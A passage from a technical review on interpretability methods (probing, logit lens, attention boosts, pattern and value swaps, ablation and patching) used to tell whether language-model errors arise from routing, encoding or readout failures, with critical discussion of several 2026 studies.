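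Probing only the last layer can also mislead. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* reports that accuracy at the last token peaked before the output layer in all 42 combinations of model and task. For transformers that had to retrieve a value by its key, accuracy averaged 94.2% at the peak and 78.3% in the final layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a gap of 32 percentage points between the best and the final layer in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. Such a drop isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that has retrieved a value no longer needs the value's location.

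### A pooled probe on images

The clearest demonstration of pooling comes from a vision model. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2-Large, a transformer that divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch and one summary token for the whole image. Each test image showed 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, out of 64 possible combinations. An image can contain something red and something square without containing a red square, so the model has to bind colours to shapes, much as a language model has to bind apple to KEY1.

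Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a representation $Z$ as

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

where $O$ lists which of the 64 objects are present. $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about that list before anyone looks at $Z$, which is 39.9 bits for these images, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's log loss can't fall below the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error, so subtracting the loss from 39.9 bits gives a lower estimate of the information. The pooled probe worked as described above, except that for each object its query also depended on which earlier objects on the list were present.

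| Vectors the probe read | Type of probe | Bits recovered | Share of 39.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| All image tokens | Pooled, with a quadratic classifier | 36.8 | 92.2% |

About half of the information was missing from the summary token, or at least a deep network could not recover it from there, but nearly all of it was still present elsewhere. When an object was in the image, the pooled probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch that showed it. The first two rows also show that a study using only linear probes would have found a third of what a quadratic probe found in the summary token.

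For language models, the experiment shows only the method, because its figures don't measure how much binding information those models keep. An image also makes the task easier in one respect, because an object's colour and shape are in the same place. A patch that shows part of a red square may supply both features before the network has linked anything, whereas KEY1 and apple start at different positions. DINOv2 also wasn't answering questions, so there were no failed trials to explain.

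### Failed sums in two large language models

Few studies of language models look at many positions and report the failed trials separately. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) comes closest. It tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). A typical question was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The question was followed by filler, such as ten dots, and then the model had to give the number without writing out any reasoning. The dots carry no content, but they give the model extra positions to compute in, and both models answered somewhat more questions correctly with filler than without.

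The researchers applied the logit lens, rather than trained probes, at every layer and every filler dot, and checked whether the top-scoring number was the first operand, the second operand or their sum. When the model answered correctly, the first operand appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two operands still appeared but the sum did not.

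To score single questions, they subtracted the average over all questions from each token's scores, then added up the results over all the filler positions and the second half of the layers. This pooling uses no learned weights. The table shows how often the right numbers ranked near the top of the pooled list of numbers, with ten dots of filler.

| Model and outcome | Questions | Both operands in the top two | Sum in the top two | Sum in the top ten |
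|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right | 244 | 34.0% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 756 | 55.4% | 2.0% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K2, right | 330 | 72.4% | 11.2% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 670 | 81.8% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models usually retrieve both facts but fail to add them. The operands take the top two places in the ranking even more often on failed questions, but the researchers point out that this is probably because no sum is competing for those places.

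There is good evidence that the model retrieved the operands in at least a majority of the failures. The missing sum is weaker evidence than it looks. On successful questions, the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer, where the logit lens shows something close to the coming output. When the model is about to give a wrong number, the correct sum will usually be absent from those layers, whatever caused the error. The logit lens would also miss a sum computed earlier in a form that the output layer doesn't translate into a number. Trained probes for the sum in the middle layers would be a stronger test.

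Even if the sum never formed, the cause could be a routing failure one step earlier. Addition needs both operands at the same position. If the first is readable at the third dot and the second at the eighth, attention still has to bring them together. If it doesn't, this would count as an encoding failure when probing for the sum, because no position holds it, but as a routing failure when probing for the operands.

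The pattern was different when the question asked for the last letter of a capital city's name. The city was among the top two words in 57.5% of Kimi K2's correct answers and 41.6% of its wrong ones. For DeepSeek V3, it was 58.3% and 47.9%, a drop barely larger than chance could explain with 144 failed questions. Brauer and colleagues infer that in some of these failures the model never retrieved the city. That seems right for a minority of the failures, since the city was still readable in more than 40% of the wrong answers.

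The filler positions are only part of the grid, and in a third task, a search confined to them would have missed information that was available a few tokens earlier. The models had to solve a short chain of equations, such as one that sets a variable to 50 and defines another as twice that value minus 21. On questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the computed value (79 in this example) was among the top five numbers at the filler positions 94.8% of the time. The starting value was among them only 21.9% of the time, although the prompt states it.

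### Studies that compare two positions

Other studies of language models have probed only two or three positions, which takes less compute but leaves more positions unexamined. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes for the right count were more than 80% accurate in most layers at the word's last token, but less accurate at the end of the prompt. No word appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probes could not have memorised the counts.

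A probe can read the count well from the vector at the end of a word, but that vector may encode the word's spelling regardless of the question. If a probe could count the letter p equally well when the question asked about the letter a, its success would show that the vector encodes the spelling, not that the model has computed the answer. A count that can be decoded at the end of the prompt is better evidence that the model has computed the answer. Datta and colleagues found that the correct count could still be decoded there when the model gave a wrong one.

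In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models stories in which someone comes to harm. The models judged how responsible or blameworthy a character was, such as a general who orders a strike without knowing that there are workers in the building. The researchers trained linear probes for five facts about the character, including whether the act was intentional and whether the character could have foreseen the result. They trained one set of probes on the last token of the prompt and another on the position from which the model predicts its verdict, after it has written out its reasoning.

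Average probe accuracy was 73.8% at the end of the prompt and 71.1% at the verdict, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher at the end of the prompt for all five models except Qwen3-8B. The probes could therefore read the facts before the model wrote anything, and on average the written reasoning did not make the facts easier to read.

This comparison can't distinguish routing failure from encoding failure. Yu and colleagues pooled right and wrong verdicts, and their earlier position is the end of the prompt, not the sentence that says what the general knew, so a loss between the two would affect both probes. Their second experiment is more useful. They pushed the vectors along the directions that the probes had found. At the verdict position, pushes at 60% of the model's depth moved the verdict in the expected direction reliably enough to pass their tests in 33 of 50 combinations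 of model, task and fact. At the end of the prompt, the effects were inconsistent and appeared mostly in the two Llama models, even though the facts were at least as readable there. Part of the difference may be that the effect of an early push has to last while the model writes out its reasoning.

No study discussed here has trained probes at every position and layer and reported the results for failed trials alone. Until someone does this for a task like KEY1, the first two rows of the table of patterns remain predictions for language models.

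### Why a readable source may still be unusable

Even if such a study found the link between apple and KEY1 at apple's position on every failed trial, the model might have no way to read it. A probe can learn to use any direction in the vector, while an attention head is limited to its trained matrices. If a head's value vectors have 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 2,048, the head can pass on at most 128 independent directions from the source. The head also has to attend to the source, which requires the link to affect the key vector in a way that matches the query.

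The link may also form too late. A head in layer 20 can't use something that first appears at the source in layer 25. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eden Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts in sequence. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers. In those cases, the information existed but formed after the layers that would have used it. A grid shows the layer at which a link becomes readable, but not which layers contain the heads that would read it.

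Pooled probes raise a further problem because they do their own routing. When a pooled probe succeeds on a failed trial, it has selected the right position and extracted the content, which the model itself may have been unable to do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may pick up information that the model's own readout cannot access. Readability is also a poor guide to influence. Mazaheri found three components whose effects on a value's readability were within 12% of one another, but whose effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

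To show that later layers use a position, an experiment has to change what is stored there. Brauer and colleagues transplanted the keys and values at the filler positions from one run into another. They paired sums that differed only in the first operand and measured how far the source run's answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Transplanting all 53 filler positions raised it by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first operand raised it by 65 places, and transplanting only the other 41 raised it by 12. So later layers use the positions that the lens picked out.

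But the model had answered both questions in each of those pairs correctly. The evidence on failed trials comes from a simpler task with one fact and one given number. When the researchers transplanted 100 dots from a correct run into a failed one, the model gave the correct run's answer 22% of the time. The later layers in at least some failed runs could therefore use good content at those positions. However, the transplanted dots may have contained the finished sum as well as the fact, and the test does not show whether the failed run's own content was usable.

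## Changing the attention weights directly

A more direct way to test whether a failed run held usable content is to leave that content in place and change only the attention it receives. If the model then answers correctly, the content was usable. Weak attention may still not have caused the original error, because a strong enough boost can outweigh a fault elsewhere.

### Operations on the softmax

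Let $S$ be a set of chosen positions, such as the tokens of KEY1's assignment, and let $a_S$ be the total attention weight that a head gives them. Adding a constant $\delta$ to their attention logits changes this share to

$$a_S'=\frac{e^{\delta}a_S}{1-a_S+e^{\delta}a_S},\qquad\text{which means that}\qquad \frac{a_S'}{1-a_S'}=e^{\delta}\,\frac{a_S}{1-a_S}$$

The constant multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen positions by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 for $\delta$ = 2 and 2,981 for $\delta$ = 8. A head that gave apple 1% of its attention would give it 7% with $\delta$ = 2 and 97% with $\delta$ = 8.

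Masking before the softmax is the same operation with $\delta=-\infty$. The chosen positions get no weight, and every other weight $a_j$ becomes $a_j/(1-a_S)$. Setting the chosen weights to zero after the softmax and rescaling the rest to sum to one gives the same result.

Suppose a head gives banana 60% of its attention and apple 30%. Masking banana rescales the remaining weights, which raises apple to 75%, whereas zeroing banana's weight without rescaling leaves apple at 30%. Zeroing without rescaling is the cleaner test of whether banana's content does harm, because it doesn't also strengthen apple. But the weights then no longer sum to one, which never happens in training.

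A researcher can also replace a head's whole attention pattern. Setting the weight of one position $k$ to 1 and all others to 0 makes the head's weighted sum equal to $v_k$. A researcher can instead transplant the pattern from a successful run by copying its weights, $a_j'=a_j^{\text{success}}$, which requires two prompts that match position for position.

None of these operations edits a value vector directly, but changing one layer's output changes the inputs to later layers. The result therefore depends on which heads, layers and positions the researcher includes. For the KEY1 task, the change should affect only the answering position. A boost at every position would also spread apple's content into the filler tokens, and the model might recover the answer from them.

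### Swapping patterns and values

The design that best distinguishes the two failures swaps attention patterns and value vectors separately between a successful run and a failed one. A head's output depends on both, so there are four combinations to compare. In the invented example below, a head attends to apple and banana with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 in the successful run, and 0.2 and 0.7 in the failed run. The remaining weight goes to an attention sink that contributes nothing to the output. Apple's value vector pushes the output towards apple by 5 in the successful run but only by 2 in the failed run. Banana's value vector pushes it in the opposite direction by 5 in both runs.

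| Attention pattern from | Value vectors from | Push towards apple |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run | Successful run | 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = +3.5 |
| Successful run | Failed run | 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = +1.1 |
| Failed run | Successful run | 0.2 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.5 |
| Failed run | Failed run | 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 × 5 = −3.1 |

The successful pattern is enough to favour apple even with the failed run's values, while better values have little effect under the failed pattern. That points to a routing failure. The opposite result would point to bad content at the source. The pattern alone contributes 4.2 and the values alone 0.6, but together they contribute 6.6. The extra 1.8 is an interaction, because better content has more effect when the head attends to it.

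The swap should cover only the heads that retrieve the fruit. Swapping both patterns and values in every head of every layer at the answering position would always restore the correct answer, because both runs have the same token there and identical attention outputs would make the vectors identical at every layer. If the model still outputs banana after both are swapped in only the retrieving heads, the cause lies in other heads or in later layers.

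Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, come close to this design. They show a model ten labelled words, add a vector representing some concept to the hidden state at one of them or at none, and ask which one they changed. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model names any position at all. They split the change in each head's output $o$ into two terms:

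$$o^{I}-o^{0}=W_O\sum_j a_j^{I}\,(v_j^{I}-v_j^{0})\;+\;W_O\sum_j (a_j^{I}-a_j^{0})\,v_j^{0}$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. The superscript 0 marks the run without an injected vector and $I$ the run with one. The first sum is the value term and the second is the attention term.

Removing the value term leaves the head with the injected run's pattern and the clean run's values, which is one of the mixed combinations. Removing the attention term does not quite give the other combination, the clean run's pattern with the injected run's values, because the value term includes the interaction. In all three models, removing the value term reduced accuracy more than removing the attention term, so the content these heads read matters more than the shift in where they attend. This comparison is between runs with and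 without an injection, so it explains how a signal gets through but not why some trials fail.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* uses the same logic in an experiment with corrupted tokens. Imposing the clean attention pattern alone mostly made results worse, so the content was at least part of the problem.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) changed the values and left the attention pattern alone. A model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is Mary, but early in training, Pythia models prefer John. Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads that favour the repeated name and replaced only their value vectors at John's first mention with vectors from a prompt that had the other name there. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution moved away from the original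 name and towards the substitute. The heads were therefore copying whatever name was represented at that position.

### Boosting the right tool

An experiment with AI agents shows how much an attention boost can achieve. Each agent's prompt lists and describes several software tools, and the agent has to call the one that fits the user's request. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, gave 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, to each of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Chen inserted each candidate tool's name at the start of the reply, measured the probability the model assigned to it, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice. By this measure, the models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 trials.

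Chen then added up the attention that each tool's definition received from the last token of the prompt, averaged over all heads and layers. The right tool received the most attention in 80% of the failures, compared with 21% expected by chance. It received less attention than the tool the model chose in only 10% of the failures. Chen concludes that the model attends to the right tool but chooses another, so the failure occurs in the readout.

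To support this, Chen compared several repairs on the same tasks. Each one used knowledge of the right answer.

| Change in favour of the right tool | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Adding 8 to attention logits for its definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Steering the residual stream towards it | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Raising the output logits of its name | 59.1% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
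| Attention boost for the description only, without the name | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
| Moving its definition to the top of the list | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Repeating its definition | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |

In Chen's interpretation of the table, editing the input prompt has little effect because the model had already found the right tool, while the internal changes affect the readout by amplifying a small lead until it determines the output.

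A separate test used invented tasks with six tools to find where in the network the effect occurs. With two models, boosting attention only in the deepest quarter of the layers raised the success rate from 81.7% to 99.2%. Boosting it in all layers gave 84.2%, and boosting it in either of the first two quarters made the right tool less probable. One would expect a decision about the output to happen in late layers, but a head that copies a tool's name into the answer would also act there.

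### What a successful boost proves

If Chen is right about the cause, the attention boost repaired nine in ten of the failures even though attention had not caused them. In the earlier example, where the attention heads contribute +3 towards apple and the MLPs −4, doubling the heads' contribution makes apple win by 2, although the MLPs caused the failure. A strong boost can therefore repair a readout failure as well as a routing failure.

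The size of the boost matters for this reason. Chen multiplied the odds in favour of the right definition by 2,981, in every head and layer and from every later position. The natural differences between good and bad runs are much smaller. In the retrieval experiment by Liu, competing text typically lowered the evidence mass from around 0.65 to around 0.25. Reversing that drop requires

$$\delta=\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}-\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx 1.7$$

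which multiplies the odds by about 5.6. A boost matched to successful runs in this way would test whether a normal amount of attention is enough to bring back the answer. With $\delta$ = 8, the model receives a strong hint about which tool to choose.

When the models wrote the whole call themselves, Chen's larger boost ($\delta$ = 8) reduced the share of calls with the right tool name from 92.9% to 20%, which shows how far outside the normal range that boost is. With $\delta$ = 2, the boost repaired 67% of the wrong names and broke 4% of the right ones, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged at 94%. The smaller boost did not help with the call's arguments, such as the city in a weather request. It repaired 13% of the calls that had failed for any reason and broke 13% of the correct ones.

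A boost can also seem to have no effect because it was never applied. In Phi-3.5-mini, the right tool's probability stayed at 0.164 at every setting of $\delta$ because the model's code ignored the altered attention mask. Researchers should check that the weights changed before reporting a null result from such an experiment.

### Whether the fault was in the readout

The 92.9% figure also raises a problem for the main finding. It means that the models named the wrong tool in only about 64 of the 900 tasks when they wrote freely, compared with 198 when Chen scored forced names. So in at least about 130 of the 198 failures, the same model would have named the right tool in ordinary use, and it is not surprising if its attention pointed to that tool. Much of the gap between the tool a model attends to and the tool it selects may come from the difference between the scoring method and the model's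 normal behaviour.

Chen's practical application suggests the same. When the forced scores were close, Chen used attention to choose among the top three candidates, without reference to the right answer. This corrected 128 errors and introduced 21, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. Attention therefore carries information about the right tool that the forced scores don't capture. But having the models write the tool's name was even more accurate.

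The attention measure has its own weaknesses. An average over all heads and layers can be highest for the right tool even when the few heads that select a tool attend to the wrong one. The measure also sums the attention weights of all tokens in a definition, so longer definitions tend to score higher.

More importantly, attention differed between successes and failures. When the models wrote freely, the right tool's lead in attention over the other tools at the last prompt token was larger in the success for about 79% of success-failure pairs. This is the pattern expected from a routing failure, in which the right tool gets some attention, perhaps even the most, but less than it needs. The figure was 89% when attention was measured from the tokens of the generated answer. Those tokens include the tool name the model had just written, which makes the measurement partly circular, but excluding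 the name from both sides of the calculation lowered the figure only to 88%.

The repairs also don't show that the fault was in the readout. Chen explains the poor results of the prompt edits by saying that they leave the right tool's lead in attention unchanged. If so, the edits never tested what more attention would do, and a routing failure would persist after them just as a readout failure would. The bias on the output logits only raised the score of the right name, so it would help after any kind of fault and could not turn a correct choice into a wrong one.

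The boosted text includes the tool's name, so part of the effect could be copying. Boosting the text without the name still repaired 43.9% of the failures (about 87 tasks), so copying can't explain the whole effect. But it also broke 38.7% of the successes (about 272 tasks), possibly because the boosted description drew attention away from the name, which the model needed to read. Since it broke about three times as many answers as it repaired, this result is poor evidence that the model had already understood which tool was right.

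Chen's last argument is that the attention boost and the steering vector repaired largely the same failures. The measure of overlap is the number of tasks that both repaired, divided by the number that at least one repaired, and it came to 0.865. Two unrelated methods that each repair 90.9% of the tasks would overlap by about 0.83 by chance:

$$\frac{0.909^2}{1-0.091^2}\approx 0.83$$

The two methods had about 167 repaired tasks in common, and chance would give about 164. The overlap is therefore very weak evidence of a common bottleneck. A readout failure remains possible, and Chen cites other studies in which the right tool could be read from hidden states, but the attention experiments do not establish that one occurred.

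### Sending heads to a different position

A better test is to predict a particular wrong answer and see whether the model gives it. Besides the gate heads, Zou and colleagues found one or two "router heads" in a later layer of each model, which help select the position the model reports. These heads normally attend to the token just after the word with the injected vector. The researchers injected a vector at one word, then set the router heads' attention to 1 on the token after a different word, which had no injected vector. The table shows what the models reported, averaged over six ways of labelling the words.

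| Model | The position the heads now read | The injected position | Another position | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 5.5% | 30.8% |

The model now gives as its answer a position where nothing happened, so a general improvement in its performance could not explain this result. In Qwen and Llama, where a head reads evidently largely determines the answer. The effect is weaker in Gemma, which still gave the injected position more often under two of the six labelling schemes.

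The heads must be bringing back the identity of the position, rather than a sign that something had changed there, because the new position had no injected vector. Other heads, the gate heads, influence whether the model uses that information. When Zou and colleagues supplied router outputs from an injected run but reset the gate heads to their clean outputs, the models answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials, compared with 24% to 38% in unaltered injected runs.

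In the KEY1 task, one could first redirect the retrieving heads' attention to banana on prompts the model answers correctly. If the output changes to banana, those heads control the choice of fruit. Redirecting their attention to apple on failed prompts would then test whether apple's content is usable. To call the original error a routing failure, one would also have to show that the same heads attended too little to apple before the change.

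### Sharp attention to random places

A transplanted attention pattern may repair an error because of where it directs attention or simply because of how concentrated that attention is. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations in models that answer questions about images. Before writing the answer, these models insert extra vectors called latent tokens, which don't correspond to words. In some of these models, the latent tokens' attention to the image is much more concentrated than that of the answer tokens.

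The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens, removed the tokens, and changed how the answer tokens distributed their attention over the image, keeping the total constant. In one version they copied the attention pattern from the latent tokens, in another they used a pattern that was just as concentrated but on random places, and in a third they directed the attention to the part of the image that contained the answer.

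| Model | Questions | Copied pattern | Random places | Correct place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

Directing attention to random places worked almost as well as copying the pattern, so the copied pattern's recovery of 36% to 47% is not good evidence that the model had been attending to the wrong places. The differences of 3 to 6 percentage points are small enough to be chance, although with so few questions the copied pattern could also have a modest real advantage.

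The absolute figures also call for caution because the models had answered every one of these questions wrongly without latent tokens, so changing an answer could only help. On a question with four options, switching at random to one of the other three would be right a third of the time, which is close to what random attention achieved. Recovery rates on failed trials therefore need to be read together with the damage to successful ones, which Chen's table makes possible.

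Dahiya and Blondin used a similar control when they replaced whole activations. In the early Pythia-160M, they replaced the vectors at John's second mention with vectors from a prompt with Alice in that position. This raised Mary's logit relative to John's by 0.95, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.92. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from disrupting the original content.

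In a related check on the invented tasks, using Chen's boost on a wrong tool reduced the right tool's probability to 2%. This shows that the boost selects a tool, but not that a lack of attention caused the failures.

### Attention without effect, and attention that suppresses

Text can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B a command-line tool that always returned an error. After the model had failed at least five times, they inserted a message into the conversation and counted how often the model gave up. They also measured the attention from the model's latest tokens to the message.

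| Message | Attention to it | Runs abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words in random order | 0.548 | 8% |

The most useful comparison is between the first-person reassurance and its scrambled version, because they contain the same words. The scrambled version received more attention but had no effect on how often the model gave up. Santana and Vico suggest that attention increased with how unusual the text was. The scrambled words presumably gave later layers little usable information, since an attention weight only scales the content at a position. The researchers measured attention in only one layer, and the versions could rank differently in other layers. They also did not change the attention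 weights directly.

Attention to an incorrect answer can help the model prefer the correct one. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, the head that does most to keep Mary's logit above John's gives 93% of its attention to John's second mention, and its output lowers John's logit. Early in training, when the model preferred John, the same head gave that position less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained head's parameters into the early model, and its average preference changed from John to Mary. This closed 35% of the gap in average preference between the early and fully trained models, and 41% to 68% of the gap in two larger models.

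This transplant changes trained parameters, so it is not a softmax-level intervention. It also changes both where the head attends and what it writes. Copying only the query and key matrices, and then only the value and output matrices, would separate the two effects.

The finding makes any experiment that masks banana in the KEY1 task harder to interpret. The mask would block heads that copy banana into the answer, but also any heads that suppress banana by attending to it. So banana's content could still have been part of the problem even if masking did not improve accuracy.

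### A softmax that changes with length

Changing the softmax itself doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, as boosting one position does, so a recovery cannot come from revealing the answer to the model. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, used this approach on a very long retrieval task. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and output the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

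On MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, BlockSearch found the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents, 18.8% among 5,000 and 0.2% among 10,000. A conventional retriever built on the same base model, which compares one vector for the query with one for each document, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range.

In BlockSearch, each document's tokens attend only to that document, and the position numbers restart with every document. The right document's vectors are therefore the same whether 500 or 10,000 documents accompany it, so distance and mixing with other text cannot have caused the collapse by weakening the information in those vectors.

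In layer 19 of 28, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the size of the output hardly changed. At every collection size tested, individual heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model produced the document's code, although this also became less frequent as the collection grew. In those cases, most of the heads' attention was spread across the many other documents. This is a routing failure through dilution, as the theory predicts.

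The first remedy multiplies the attention logits by a factor that grows with $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of documents. To see why this helps, treat each document as a single item and suppose that the right one leads all the others by $\Delta$. If the factor is $\ln N/\ln N_0$, where $N_0$ is the number of documents in training, the evidence mass becomes

$$a^*=\frac{1}{1+N e^{-\Delta\ln N/\ln N_0}}=\frac{1}{1+N^{\,1-\Delta/\ln N_0}}$$

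With $N_0 = 256$ documents in training and a lead of $\Delta = 8$, the right document gets 92% of the attention. Among 10,000 documents, it would get 23% with an ordinary softmax and 98% with the adjusted one. With the adjustment, adding documents doesn't dilute the attention as long as $\Delta$ is greater than $\ln N_0$. Gollapudi and colleagues also tried a length-dependent attention sink, which barely helped. That makes sense, because a sink reduces the weight on the right document and the others in equal proportion.

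Their other successful remedy restricts attention at the intermediate layers to only some of the documents, which reduces $N$ itself. The two remedies together raised accuracy among 10,000 documents from 0.2% to either 18.8% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures), close to the conventional retriever's 20.2%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the modified model reached 78.5% and the conventional retriever 79.5%.

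This is stronger evidence for a routing failure than Chen's boost, because the unchanged sources, the measured loss of attention and the recovery are all consistent with one. The adjustment for length is the more specific of the two remedies, because removing documents from attention also removes competing codes that later layers might have favoured. Part of the gain from removing them could therefore come from easier readout. The model was also small and trained for a single task, and in the earlier test by Gao and colleagues, uniformly sharper attention did not help an ordinary language model.

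Dilution does not explain all of the errors. Even the modified BlockSearch misses the right document for about four in five MS MARCO queries. The collections contain many documents that closely resemble the right one, and some of them may score higher. In those cases, sharper attention makes the error worse. If a wrong document's attention logit is 1 higher than the right one's, it gets 2.7 times the right document's weight under the ordinary softmax, and 5.3 times the right document's weight under the adjusted one with 10,000 documents.

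## Tests for information that arrives but is overridden

Boosting attention strongly enough can correct an error that attention did not cause, so experiments on attention weights cannot rule out a readout failure. To look for one, researchers estimate how much each attention layer and MLP near the end of the model contributes to the wrong answer. They use the logit lens, direct logit attribution, ablation and patching, but each method can attribute the error to the wrong component.

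### Dividing the blame between attention and MLPs

A researcher can apply the logit lens at three points in a layer: to the vector that enters it, to the vector after attention has added its output, and to the vector after the MLP has added its own. If the top word is apple before the MLP and banana after it, that MLP's output changed the top word, but earlier layers may have contributed to the change. Suppose apple leads banana by 3 logits and three successive MLPs each cut the lead by 1.1. Apple is still ahead after the second MLP, so the top word changes only at the third, even though all three contributed equally.

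The lens is even less reliable when applied to the output of a single head. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, point out that this leaves out the other heads in the layer and whatever the residual stream already contains. They instead subtract the head's output from the stream and measure how much the token's probability under the lens falls.

Direct logit attribution calculates each component's share of apple's final lead over banana. For a component with output $c$, the share is

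$$D(c)=\frac{\gamma\odot c}{\operatorname{rms}(h)}\cdot\left(w_{\text{apple}}-w_{\text{banana}}\right)$$

Here $w_{\text{apple}}$ and $w_{\text{banana}}$ are the two words' vectors in the unembedding matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The learned scale $\gamma$ and the root mean square of the final vector $h$ come from the final normalisation step. Some researchers use one word's logit instead of the difference between two words' logits. This can mislead, because a component that adds 5 to every word's logit changes no probability.

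Attribution measures only direct contributions. Suppose a head in layer 20 writes a vector that doesn't directly affect either fruit's logit, and an MLP in layer 30 responds to that vector by adding 4 to banana's logit. Attribution assigns all 4 to the MLP and nothing to the head, although removing the head would remove the error. For this reason, Kukreja and colleagues treat their attribution scores as a measure of alignment and rely on interventions for causal claims.

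Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an average over other prompts. Zeroing gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. Averaging avoids this but keeps whatever the other prompts have in common. Any change in the answer shows that the component affected it, but only a change to the right answer can show that the component was overriding the right answer.

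Patching becomes less informative closer to the output. If a researcher replaces the whole vector at the answering position after the last layer, the model will always give the other run's answer, whatever caused the error. The replaced vector also combines the outputs of attention and MLPs, so researchers have to patch them separately to measure how much each contributed to the error.

Even separate patches may not show whether enough information arrived, because an MLP receives only the vector at its own position. If two prompts end in the same token, any difference between an MLP's outputs at the answering position originates in what attention brought there, in that layer or an earlier one. A late MLP may therefore write banana only because too little information about apple arrived. To call the error a readout failure, a researcher should show that the vector entering the MLP already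 favours apple, or contains as much information about apple as it does when the model succeeds.

### Counting repeated words

Venkatesh makes the most specific claim that an MLP overrides information. Five models must count how many times the word "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8, Llama-3.2-3B answers 14, and two larger Qwen models answer correctly.

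Linear probes at the last token predicted the count well in all three failing models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the variance in the count that the probe explained ($R^2$) was above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. In the other two models, $R^2$ was 0.95 or higher at the layers where the wrong number took over.

The logit lens showed each model switching to the wrong number in an MLP at 85% to 93% of its depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top number was 12 before the MLP of layer 14 (of 16) and 8 after it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the MLP of layer 26 (of 28) changed the top number from 10 to 14. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count.

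In the 1B model, however, the MLP displaced the number 12, not the correct 10. The top number entering the layer was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. In the 3B model it was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so it was right for only one of the three. Venkatesh cites this constancy as evidence that the MLP reacts to the list's format, not its length. But it also suggests that the model had not turned the count into an answer before the MLP. The Qwen model can't be used to test this, because its tokenizer splits 10 into two digits and the lens tracks only one.

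The ablations test the claim more directly. The table shows the models' answers with the MLP intact, with its output set to zero, and with its output replaced by an average over prompts that list different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, zeroed | 3B, zeroed | 3B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
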